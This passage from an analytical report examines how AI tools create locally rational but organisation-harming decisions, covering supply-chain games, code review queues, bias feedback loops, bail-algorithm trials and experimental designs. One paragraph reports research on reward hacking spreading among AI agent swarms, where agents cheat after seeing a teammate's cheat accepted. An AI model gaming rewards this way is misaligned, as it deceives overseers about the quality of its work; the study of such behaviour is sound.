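| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 1.8 | 47–80% | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 3.3 | 52–84% | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 2.4 | At most 27% | +169 |

The increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance, since each model faced only ten patterns of demand. The Claude models did worse with the warnings in all ten. Sonnet lost the most and took the least account of what it had already ordered. Sterman's players counted about a third of what they had ordered, and Sonnet counted even less. It kept ordering extra while the port was closed and nothing could arrive.

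The first column also shows that steady orders don't guarantee low costs. The Sonnet chain's orders varied less than customer demand in normal weather, yet it cost 77% more to run than the simple rule, mainly because it held more stock. All four models ran with little time to reason and one set of instructions, so other settings might give better results.

### When writing code becomes faster than checking it

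The same problem can arise between steps of a single job. Programmers write changes to software, colleagues review them, and the organisation tests and releases them. If an AI tool speeds up the writing, the reviewers have more work to do.

Suppose a team writes 40 changes a week and its reviewers can handle 50. If changes arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review, a standard queueing formula gives the average time a change spends in review:

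*time in review = 1 ÷ (review capacity − changes arriving)*

| | Changes written per week | Review capacity per week | Average time in review (working days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 40 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Faster writing | 48 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Faster writing and reviewing | 48 | 60 | 0.4 |

Writing 20% more code makes each change wait five times as long for review. The programmers have done what the company asked, and a manager who counts finished changes will see an improvement. If reviewers respond by hurrying, more faults reach customers. For example, if one change in ten contains a fault and reviewers catch 60% of faults instead of 80%, the number of faults released each week rises from 0.8 to 1.9. Like Acme with its new forecast, the company needs to change the next step as well.

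AI tools raise individual output. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined three field experiments in which companies gave randomly chosen programmers an AI assistant. Across 4,867 programmers, those with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks, though the estimate is imprecise.

It is less certain that the organisation delivers more. In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring programmers' work, examined more than 10,000 programmers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but their review times were 91% longer, and Faros found no clear gain for companies as a whole. The figures match the queueing example, but they are correlations, and teams that adopt AI early may differ from others in other ways.

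Google's research programme on software delivery, DORA, surveys thousands of technology workers each year. In its 2024 report, greater use of AI was associated with slightly slower delivery and less stable software. In the 2025 report, it was associated with faster delivery, but the software was still less stable. Delivery may have sped up because organisations had begun to adapt their reviews and releases to the new pace, but a survey can't establish that. Coding tools have improved a great deal since these studies and can now review changes as well as write them, so the slowest step in 2026 may be elsewhere, such as deciding what to build.

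### How biases can grow over time

Mistakes can also return to the person or machine that made them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in which working with a biased AI system made people more biased. The effect was larger than when people influenced one another. Glickman and Sharot say this is because AI systems tend to exaggerate biases in their training data and because people perceive advice from AI differently from advice from other people.

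A model trained to match people's decisions as accurately as possible can exaggerate their bias. Suppose a company's clerks judge borderline suppliers, half of whom are suitable, and reject 55% because they are slightly too strict. If the suppliers' files contain no clue to which ones the clerks will reject, the model does best by rejecting every borderline supplier. It then matches the clerks' decisions 55% of the time, compared with 50.5% if it rejected a random 55%. Rejecting them all increases the bias from 5 percentage points to 50.

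Files usually contain some clues, so suppose the model only triples the clerks' bias, from 5 points to 15. The clerks see its advice and move a fifth of the way towards it, which raises their own bias to 7. Next year the company retrains the model on their new decisions. Each round multiplies the clerks' bias by

*1 + w × (a − 1)*

where *a* is how much the model multiplies the bias in its training data and *w* is how far the clerks move towards the model. Here the result is 1.4. After three rounds the clerks' bias is almost 14 points. The records give no warning, because they don't show which rejections the clerks would have made without the model.

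The loop can also reduce bias. If the company trained the model on suppliers' actual performance, and the model had no bias, *a* would be zero and the same clerks would lose a fifth of their bias each year. Training the model this way requires letting some rejected suppliers through as a test.

AI agents can also learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (November 2026) reports that among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

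#### Learning together and settling too early

People and machines that learn from each other can also stop looking for better ideas. Knudsen and Srikanth (2014), in *Coordinated Exploration*, simulated two specialists searching for a good joint solution. They found that the pair can develop joint myopia, where both narrow their search and settle on a poor combination. Neither specialist was a machine, but the problem could arise with one. Suppose a program recommends which products a shop should promote, and the staff learn to sell those products well. The sales figures then make the recommendations look right, and nobody finds out whether the staff could have sold other products better.

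Sturm and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*, simulated organisations in which people and machine-learning systems both contribute knowledge. The machines reduced the need for people to explore new ideas. Relying on them could also help an organisation learn in a fast-changing environment, if it invested heavily in setting them up and coordinated them well with its staff. Human adjustments to the machines mostly helped, but under some conditions they did little good or even harm. The simulations suggest that whether adding machines narrows an organisation's search depends on who keeps exploring and on whether the machines' knowledge is good to begin with.

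#### Do people lose the skill to check?

A person can dampen a machine's errors only while they can still do the job. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

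If the doctors had lost some of their skill, a hospital could gain from AI on the days it uses the system and do worse on the days it doesn't. But the study didn't randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the system arrived, so the patients may have differed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 afterwards, and that tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. Loss of skill is a less certain explanation because even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, fewer than they had found without it before. A heavier workload or a change in the patients could have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations.

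### Delay, coupling, shared errors and feedback

The longer a decision takes to have an effect, the more harm a machine's overreaction does. In Chen, Drezner and colleagues' formula, a four-week average amplifies demand by a factor of at least 1.6 when *L* is 1, and at least 5 when *L* is 4. A machine that only speeds up paperwork or deliveries could therefore steady a supply chain without forecasting anything. A machine that reacts faster while deliveries take just as long is more likely to unsettle it.

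Coupling is how strongly one unit's choices affect another. Spare stock or spare time weakens it. In their last experiment, Croson and colleagues gave every player extra stock at the start, and orders swung less, even though the players were no better at predicting one another. Machines are often good at finding and removing such reserves. This saves money for the unit that held them, but it lets the next mistake spread to other units.

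When branches share one machine, errors that used to cancel out can add up. Suppose ten branches order from one central warehouse, and each has its own forecaster with a typical error of 20 units. If the errors are independent, some branches order too much while others order too little, and the typical error in the total is about 63 units (20 × √10). The company then replaces the forecasters with one model whose typical error is 10 units in each branch. If the model makes the same error in every branch, the typical error in the total rises to 100 units, so the warehouse is worse off even though each branch's typical error has halved. The warehouse would be worse off whenever the correlation between the branches' errors was above one third. Below that, the model would help both the branches and the warehouse.

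Feedback on outcomes determines whether an error lasts. The company with the strict clerks could check some of its decisions against suppliers' actual performance. Because the clerks' bias grows by 40% a year, the checks would have to remove more than 29% of it each year to make it shrink. If they removed 20%, the bias would still grow by 12% a year, but the company would have good reason to think the checks were working, because each one did correct some mistakes.

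## How can an organisation detect local rationality?

To detect local rationality, an organisation has to find out whether its people, with the machine's help, make good decisions given their own goals, and whether those decisions together produce a good result. A bad result is a sign of local rationality if the decisions behind it were good given those goals, and otherwise the decisions were errors.

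### Comparing the person, the machine and both together

The usual starting point is to compare people alone, the machine alone and both together, as the meta-analysis of 106 experiments did. This comparison can reveal synergy, but not how good the combination could have been.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds a rational benchmark. It is the score of an imaginary decision-maker who uses all the information in each case to choose whichever answer is more likely to be right, the person's or the machine's.

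Suppose an insurer's staff and a machine judge the same 1,000 claims as valid or invalid. They agree on 650 claims and are right about 550 of them. Of the 350 claims they disagree on, 200 are routine and 150 are unusual. The machine is right on 160 of the routine claims, and the staff are right on 110 of the unusual ones. The benchmark decision-maker follows the machine on routine claims and the staff on unusual ones.

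When the real staff see the machine's advice, they follow it in 230 of the 350 disagreements, but 90 of those are unusual claims.

| | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Staff alone | 700 |
| Machine alone | 750 |
| Rational benchmark | 820 |
| Best possible score when following the machine 230 times | 806 |
| Staff with the machine | 742 |

The staff fall 78 decisions short of the benchmark. Only 14 of these are lost by following the machine 230 times instead of 200, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and the other 64 by following it on the wrong claims, or discrimination loss. A manager who saw only that staff follow the machine too often might tell them to follow it less. But if they cut back to 200 claims with the same mix of routine and unusual ones, their score would fall to about 737.

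Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with a machine about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suggested that explanations didn't help because they made people rely on the machine too much. People did rely on it too much, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the machine's advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the machine was so much better than the participants that even the benchmark barely improved on it, so the experiment could hardly have found synergy, however well people behaved.

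The benchmark depends on whose payoffs it uses. The hurried purchasing clerk would do well on a benchmark that counted all errors equally, but perhaps badly on one that used the company's real costs. An organisation can therefore calculate the loss twice, once with the payoffs its staff face and once with its own. If the loss is small under the staff's payoffs but large under the organisation's, that suggests local rationality. A large loss under both suggests error.

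Many studies use cruder measures, such as trust questionnaires, which record how people feel about a machine but not what they do with its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on a machine appropriately. They used three competing definitions of "appropriately", and 20 of them tested novices. Pay is another weakness. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on experiments with online workers. Of the 88 that described the pay, 41 mentioned only a base payment. People on a flat fee have little financial reason to check the machine, so their behaviour is a poor guide to that of staff with targets and bonuses.

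### When the right answer is missing

All these comparisons require knowing the right answer for every case, but a court can learn whether defendants would commit a crime while awaiting trial only if it releases them. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decisions they want to evaluate determine which outcomes they can see.

Suppose judges jail some defendants because of threats they made in court, and the algorithm's data don't include those threats. The algorithm rates these defendants as low-risk. Its low-risk group appears safe in the records, but only because judges have already jailed the dangerous defendants in it. A court that let the algorithm decide alone would release those defendants.

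Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, worked around this problem in a study of bail by using differences between judges. Some judges release more defendants than others, and cases reach them more or less at random. Imagine that a lenient judge and a strict one each receive 100 similar defendants:

- The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 commit a new crime.
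- The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 commit a new crime.
- The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and jails the top ten. Six of these had committed a new crime, so 80 people remain free and 12 of them offend.

The algorithm has now released as many people as the strict judge, but three fewer of them offended. All 90 people had been free, so nobody had to guess their outcomes. But the method can't show what would have happened if the algorithm had released any of the ten people the lenient judge jailed. The algorithm's result also benefits from anything the lenient judge noticed about those ten.

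Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. When they trained an algorithm to predict judges' decisions instead of defendants' behaviour, judges seemed to be treating irrelevant details as informative. That would be a mistake by the judges' own standards rather than local rationality. They also warn that anyone comparing judges with an algorithm must state which payoffs the comparison covers, since a judge may care about more than the risk of crime.

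### Do experts know something the algorithm can't use?

Even if an algorithm is more accurate than people on average, people may have private information that could improve its predictions. One way to find out is to test whether experts can distinguish between cases that the algorithm can't.

Suppose 100 patients have identical medical records, and 20 of them later suffer a serious complication. An algorithm that uses only those records has to give all 100 the same risk, 20%. Doctors who examine the patients admit 30 of them to hospital. If 14 of those 30 have complications, compared with 6 of the other 70, the doctors probably know something that isn't in the records.

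In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can use a standard score based on nine facts about the patient to help decide whom to admit. The researchers took a sample of 2,893 of these patients and grouped those with identical facts, which produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. This was enough to suggest that doctors had extra information on average, but not to show which patients it helped with.

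The researchers also grouped patients who had the same score. Within most groups, doctors' decisions still predicted which patients would do badly. This shows that doctors had information that the score did not capture, although a better algorithm might have captured it.

Their main method, a compromise between these two, forms groups in which no algorithm from a chosen family can do much to predict which patients will do badly. With a family of small decision trees, the method reduced more than 5,000 possible patient profiles to seven groups, and the doctors' judgement still added information.

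Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, prove how much such information is worth. Within each group,

*squared error using the expert + 4 × covariance² ≤ squared error of any algorithm in the family + 2α*

The covariance measures how closely the expert's judgement tracks the outcome, and α is the most that any algorithm's predictions can vary with the outcome inside the group. For the 100 identical patients, α is zero and the covariance is 0.14 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.08. The lowest squared error an algorithm can achieve is 0.16. Using the doctors' decisions must reduce that error by at least 4 × 0.08², or about 0.026, and in this example the reduction is 0.03.

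Alur, Raghavan and Shah also tested the method on diagnosing collapsed lungs from chest X-rays. Doctors did no better than the algorithms on average, but their judgement could improve on the best available algorithm for nearly 30% of patients. The method could identify these patients in advance. A hospital that compared only average accuracy might automate the whole task and lose what doctors' judgement adds for these patients.

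The test shows that experts have useful information, but not that they use it well when they overrule a machine. The result also depends on the family of algorithms. For example, if the hospital starts recording what doctors notice at the bedside, a new algorithm might use that information.

### A randomised trial in a court

An organisation can test most directly whether a machine helps by giving people its advice in randomly chosen cases and withholding it in the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person may go free on a signed promise to return or must deposit cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date,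 commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. The table shows interim results for 1,891 people.

| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| People | 943 | 948 |
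| Signed promise, then a new crime | 211 | 202 |
| Signed promise, no new crime | 494 | 503 |
| Cash bail | 238 | 243 |

A judge can err by accepting a promise from someone who goes on to offend, or by requiring bail from someone who would not have offended without it. Nobody can count the unnecessary bail decisions, but Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that researchers can still use the trial to measure how the tool changes the total error rate.

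Because the two groups are random, they should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble after a signed promise. If the judge accepts promises from more of these people with the tool, the judge must be requiring bail from correspondingly fewer of them. Therefore

*change in error rate = change in the share who sign and offend − change in the share who sign and don't offend*

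With the figures in the table, this is (21.31 − 22.38) − (53.06 − 52.39) = −1.74 percentage points. An improvement this small could easily be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement when they used more refined estimates. The judge paid some attention to the tool, agreeing with its recommendation in 76% of cases after seeing it and 70% without it.

The trial can't show exactly how well the tool would have done alone. In the group where the judge decided without the tool, she or he required bail from 89 people for whom the tool recommended a signed promise. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved without bail, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst possible results. Even with this uncertainty, the tool alone would have required more unnecessary bail than the judge did. Whether that makes the tool worse overall depends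 on how harmful each type of error is. For violent crime, the judge was preferable if unnecessary bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed offender. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63.

The same method can evaluate a machine that was not part of the trial, since researchers need only its recommendations for the recorded cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the language model Llama 3 this way. It also recommended more unnecessary bail than the judge required, though newer models might do better.

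#### Why better decisions might have changed nothing

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for the whole trial. Decisions moved modestly towards the tool's recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, for example, 45% were allowed to sign a promise when the tool was available, compared with 58% when it wasn't. But 28% of people in the group with the tool committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly between the groups either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the wider evidence and similarly conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on decisions before trial and at sentencing.

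Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. The tool was poor at separating high-risk people from low-risk ones, and bail itself may have deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If so, even perfect predictions could have changed little.

The error rate counts bail as correct for anyone who would offend after signing a promise, even if that person would also offend after paying bail. A court could therefore reduce its error rate without preventing any crime. Before improving a prediction, an organisation should therefore check that the decision based on it can affect the outcome.

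### When people compete for the same stock

The court could randomise individual cases because one defendant's bail seldom affects another's behaviour. In a company, people often share stock, staff or equipment, so randomising individual cases can give the wrong answer.

Suppose two groups of salespeople share a stock of 50 units, and each group normally sells 25. The company picks one group at random and gives it a tool that predicts which customers are about to order. That group reserves stock earlier and sells more.

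| | Group with the tool | Group without the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| During the trial | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| If both groups get the tool | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The company sells no more than it did before the trial. The group with the tool gained ten units, reaching 35, and the other group lost the same ten, falling to 15. Comparing the groups counts those ten units twice and gives an effect of 20. If the company then buys the tool for everyone, sales go back to 25 each and it has to pay for the tool. The salespeople acted sensibly throughout. Randomisation made the groups comparable at the start, but it couldn't stop one group from taking the other's stock.

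Sharing resources can also hide a tool's benefit. If a tool helps some doctors discharge patients sooner, the beds they free may go to patients of doctors without the tool. Both groups of patients then do better, and the difference between them understates the gain.

#### Randomising whole units

One solution is to randomise whole units that don't share resources. The company could choose some warehouses at random and give the tool to everyone who draws on their stock. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, recommend considering this in hospitals, where doctors may compete for intensive-care beds. Each hospital or site then has a single policy, and its total result includes any gains and losses that its staff cause one another.

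The drawback is a loss of precision, because people at the same site tend to have similar results. If each site has *m* people and the correlation between their results is *r*, the trial is worth about as much as one with

*number of people ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

independent participants. With 20 warehouses, 50 salespeople at each and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 salespeople are worth only about 170.

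#### Randomising time periods

A company with one warehouse can instead randomise by week, giving everyone the tool in some weeks and no one in others. However, one week's decisions can affect the next week's results. Suppose the warehouse receives 50 units a week and keeps a small reserve. In a week with the tool, the salespeople sell 55 units by drawing five from the reserve. In the next week, without it, they sell 45 because five units refill the reserve. The trial shows a gain of ten units a week, but the company has sold 100 units in two weeks, the same number it would have sold without the tool.

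Using longer periods and leaving out the first few days after each switch both reduce this problem. The company should also record how much stock is left at the end of each period.

### Testing a prediction and a rule together

These trials show whether a tool helps under the organisation's current rules, but not whether it would help more if an adjacent rule changed too. A factorial trial tests this by trying every combination of the two changes, as the Acme simulation did with its forecast and its capacity rule.

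Suppose a company has 40 depots and assigns ten at random to each combination. The table shows average lost sales per depot each month.

| | Old capacity rule | New capacity rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Old forecast** | 30 | 28 |
| **New forecast** | 24 | 15 |

The new forecast alone saves six units and the new rule alone saves two, but together they save 15. The extra seven are the complementarity between them.

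Measuring complementarity takes a large trial. If results typically differ between depots by six units, the standard error of a comparison between two halves of the depots is

*6 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 1.9*

The complementarity depends on four averages of ten depots each, so its standard error is

*6 × √(4/10) = 3.8*

Seven units is less than twice 3.8, so a result this large could still be due to chance. The company would need 160 depots to measure the complementarity as precisely as it can measure the forecast's average effect with 40.

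### Simulating the links between decisions

Most companies don't have 160 depots, but they can simulate them. A company can compare partial-model and whole-model tests to find, at low cost, the rules most likely to clash, and then run real trials only on those rules.

A simulation can reproduce the past and still wrongly predict the effect of a change. Suppose a company has always delivered more or less on time. In one model, customers who wait too long leave forever, and in another they return a month later. Both models match the company's sales records, because few customers have ever had to wait, but they give different estimates of what extra capacity is worth.

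Validation therefore has to do more than check the fit. The modeller can compare each rule with what staff do, test the model on records not used to build it, and vary the uncertain numbers to see whether the conclusion changes. The strongest check is to use the model to predict the result of a small real change before the company makes it. If the two models above predict different results from adding capacity at one depot, trying it there would help the modeller choose between them.

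Machine learning can help with some of this. *Integration of System Dynamics and Machine Learning* (Kuşpınar, Emeç and Erkayman) reviews 58 studies from 2001 to 2026 that combine the two methods.

| Use of machine learning | Studies |
|---|---|
| Working alongside the system dynamics model, for example to supply forecasts | 37 |
| Searching for better policies | 9 |
| Learning the model's structure from data | 7 |
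| Estimating the model's numbers | 5 |

Estimating a model's unknown quantities may be the most useful of these for detecting local rationality, although it is the least common. Kuşpınar and colleagues describe work by Rahmandad and others (2025), who trained a neural network to estimate 12 such quantities in a model of an epidemic, including how far people reduce their contacts. The network gives a range of plausible values for each quantity, much faster than earlier methods. With such ranges, a company could check whether two rules clash under all the plausible values or only under a few.

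Policy search is riskier, since a program that looks for the best simulated result may find a policy that works only because of a mistake in the model. The review names validation as one of the main gaps in this research.

### How people change with repeated use

A tool's effect can change as people get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (July 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with this, and they propose four measures. For example, an insurer could randomly divide its claims reviewers into four groups and compare their accuracy in week 10.

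| Experience with the tool | Correct decisions in week 10 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Got it for the first time in week 10 | 80% |
| Had it from week 1 | 76% |
| Had it from week 1 and lost it in week 10 | 67% |

- The **immediate effect** is what the tool does for a new user: 80 − 70 = +10 points.
- The **habituation effect** is what earlier use changes for people who have the tool: 76 − 80 = −4 points.
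- The **global effect** compares always having the tool with never having it: 76 − 70 = +6 points. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The **skilling effect** is what earlier use does to people once the tool is gone: 67 − 70 = −3 points.

A manager who reports the result of a one-week trial would claim ten points, but the company will eventually get six. The negative habituation effect might mean that reviewers have begun to accept everything or to ignore the tool. The figures can't show which, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing the users. The skilling effect addresses the question that the Polish colonoscopy study did not answer, because it compares people who have lost a tool with similar people who never had it.

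Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four. Some people always have the tool, some never have it, some start using it at different times, and some stop using it at different times.

The Dane County trial couldn't separate these effects because it randomised cases, so the same judge kept switching between having the tool and not. Imai and colleagues looked for signs that one case affected the next and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

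They also calculate how far such a trial can go wrong. In one of their models, people agree with the tool more often the more they have used it, whether or not it is right. Over a long trial, the error in the measured effect approaches

*−(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b*

Here *p* is the share of cases with the tool, *a* is the tool's accuracy, and *b* is how much constant use raises a person's chance of agreeing with it. If *p* is 0.5, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, the trial understates the benefit by four percentage points, because people who see the tool in only half their cases form only half the habit of agreeing with it. If people instead learn from the tool's mistakes to ignore it, the trial overstates the benefit.

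The proposed design needs many participants. In simulations of growing agreement with strong habits, it took at least 175 decision-makers for the design to be more accurate overall than randomising cases. With weak habits, it took about 3,700. The design also assumes that users don't affect one another and that the tool stays the same. A company whose staff share stock would therefore have to randomise whole sites, and testing a language model that changes during the trial would require a different method.

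### A procedure for finding local rationality

An organisation can try these methods roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and stop when the next one would cost more than the loss it might uncover.

| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down each unit's goal, the organisation's goal and another arrangement that is available. | Where the goals conflict | Whether the conflict costs anything |
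| 2. Check that the decision can change the outcome. | Whether a better prediction could matter | Whether people would use it well |
| 3. Compare the person, the machine and both with the rational benchmark, using the unit's payoffs and then the organisation's. | Whether the loss looks like error or local rationality | Outcomes missing from the records, or effects on other units |
| 4. Test whether experts can tell apart cases that look the same to the machine. | Where full automation would lose information | Whether the experts overrule the machine well |
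| 5. Simulate the linked rules. | Which adjacent rules are likely to clash with the prediction | How large the real effect is |
| 6. Randomise whole units or time periods, varying the prediction and the adjacent rule together. | What the changes are worth to all the units in the trial | Effects on units outside the trial, or after it ends |
| 7. Stagger when people start and stop using the tool. | Whether habits or lost skills change the result | How people will respond to a different tool |

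## What can an organisation do to reduce local rationality?

An organisation that has found local rationality can change what its machine predicts, the rules that use the prediction, what each unit knows and aims for, or who makes the final decision. All of these have drawbacks, and some create a new local goal that can itself cause problems.

### Predicting something closer to the outcome

If an algorithm chooses the wrong patients because it uses a stand-in for health, such as the cost of care, its developers can train it on a measure of health instead. Sometimes a small change is enough, as when a penalty for bias cut simulated outages at the Citi Bike station from 72 to about 29.

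The drawback is that final outcomes are often rare and slow to appear. Suppose 2,000 of a phone company's 10,000 customers complain in a year and 100 leave. The company wants to stop people leaving, but it has 20 times as many cases for training a model to predict complaints. Chance would move the yearly number of leavers by about 10%, and the number of complaints by only 2%. The company has to weigh the greater precision of predicting complaints against the fact that it really wants to predict who will leave.

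An organisation that can predict an outcome perfectly may still not know where a decision would help. The Colorado caseworkers needed to know how much a visit would lower a child's risk. An agency can usually learn this only by comparing similar families with and without visits.

### Retuning adjacent rules

When a forecast improves, the rules that use it may need to change too, as Acme's capacity rule did. A company can list every rule that uses a forecast and recheck each one when the forecast's error changes.

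Suppose the shop with perishable goods was using the right rule for its old forecast, which was to order 26 units more than the mean. If it halves its forecast error but still adds 26 units, its expected cost falls from 35 to 26. Cutting the margin to 13 units lowers the cost further, to 18, so adjusting the margin saves almost as much as improving the forecast.

Retuning too early can lose this gain. If the new forecast's typical error turns out to be 15 units instead of 10, the smaller margin costs 29, compared with 28 for the old one. The shop should therefore measure the new error over enough weeks before it cuts its stock.

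### Sharing information and goals

The castings factory could charge its purchasing department $10 a year for each casting in storage. The yearly delivery would then cost the department $62,400 and monthly deliveries $60,500. The manager would choose monthly deliveries without having to know anything else about the warehouse.

The charge has to stay accurate. If the warehouse later has space to spare and the real cost of storage falls to $5, the yearly delivery becomes $850 cheaper for the factory, but a manager who is still charged $10 will turn it down.

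A bonus based on the whole factory's profit avoids the need to set such a charge, but it gives each manager little reason to act. A manager who receives 0.1% of the profit earns $1.90 by saving the factory $1,900.

Shared information can also help, as it did when language models in the beer game could see one another's stock. It wasn't enough in the typhoon game, where the companies also needed to know which of them should act on the warning.

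### Paying reviewers to catch errors

Payment can make people check more carefully. In the experiment with a bonus for difficult images, it did so but also slowed them down. In the film-question experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues found that paying people for accuracy made them more likely to override the AI's advice, which was useful because the advice was nearly always wrong.

The insurance reviewer needs a larger incentive to check claims. If the machine errs in 2% of claims, a check has a 1.6% chance of catching an error and costs the reviewer 5. The reviewer already loses 50 for each missed error, so a bonus of 262.50 for each one caught would make checking worthwhile. The bonus would cost the company an average of 4.20 per claim, much less than the 16 that a check saves.

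If the machine's error rate falls to 0.5%, the bonus would have to rise to 1,200, which is more than the 1,000 that a missed error costs. At that point the company should stop paying for checks on every claim.

The bonus also creates new local goals. Reviewers might reject valid claims to collect it, so someone has to check the claims they reject. They would also lose income if the machine improved, which gives them a reason not to report the cause of its errors.

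### Giving each case to whoever does better

An organisation can send each type of case to the person or the machine, whichever handles it better. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) describes a version called learning to defer, in which the machine decides some cases and passes the rest to an expert.

Suppose a machine is right in 80% of all cases. A doctor is right in 90% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and half of all cases are familiar.

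| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Doctor decides all cases | 75% |
| Machine decides all cases | 80% |
| Doctor decides familiar cases, machine decides the rest | 85% |

If doctors choose which cases to keep, the result depends on how well they know their own ability. A doctor who expects to be right in 85% of unfamiliar cases will keep them all, and the hospital would do better with the machine alone. A doctor who expects to be right in only 75% of familiar cases will hand everything over, which wastes the doctor's skill.

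People sometimes keep decisions that they should hand over. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which concern for how others saw them made participants follow an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew that the recommendations were 85% accurate, but the answers they replaced them with were right only about 25% of the time. Some participants may have known their own limits but cared more about appearing independent. If so, better knowledge of their ability would not have changed their decisions.

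Experience doesn't always correct a wrong belief. Chen, Hu and Li cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which an analyst can overrule a machine and never deliberately tests its accuracy. The analyst may never learn whether the machine's judgement is better than their own.

The organisation can assign cases based on records of past accuracy instead of people's self-assessment. To do this, it needs enough outcomes for each person and type of case, and it must update the records regularly as people and machines change.

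An organisation could also have the machine give no advice on some cases. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) proposes that people who consider themselves experts would then spend less effort deciding whether to trust the machine, and would accept more of the advice it did give. People who doubt their own expertise might not benefit in this way.

### Limiting overrides

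A limit on overrides forces people to decide which ones matter most. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker with a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed number of periods. In each period, two households need the same housing place. The default policy gives it to the worse-off household, but the caseworker can use an override to give it to the other household, which might benefit more.

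The gain from an override is the difference between the two households' benefits. It is zero when the default choice is already better, which happens half the time. With *k* overrides left, the best rule is to use one when

*gain now ≥ future value of k overrides − future value of k − 1 overrides*

The right-hand side is what the caseworker expects to lose later by having one override fewer.

Suppose a caseworker has one override and two weeks left to use it. Each week there is a 50% chance of no gain, a 40% chance of a gain of 3 and a 10% chance of a gain of 24. The average gain next week is 3.6, so the caseworker should pass up a gain of 3 this week. If there were instead an even chance each week of gaining 7.2 or nothing, the average would still be 3.6, but the caseworker should take the first gain available.

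Overrides are therefore worth saving when a few cases matter far more than the rest, and worth using sooner when most gains are similar. Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying all the gains by the same number doesn't change how often the best rule uses an override, because the threshold changes in proportion.

The researchers compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The city had no scoring tool at the time, so the researchers trained a small decision tree to reproduce the usual placements. They counted a placement as an override when it differed from the tree's prediction.

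Caseworkers seemed to respond to the space available. When the tree predicted transitional housing, the odds that a caseworker would choose a shelter instead were 4.8% lower for each additional household that had left transitional housing in the previous week, and 2.6% higher for each additional departure from a shelter. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Caseworkers may have used their discretion early in the week, or unusual cases may have waited over the weekend.

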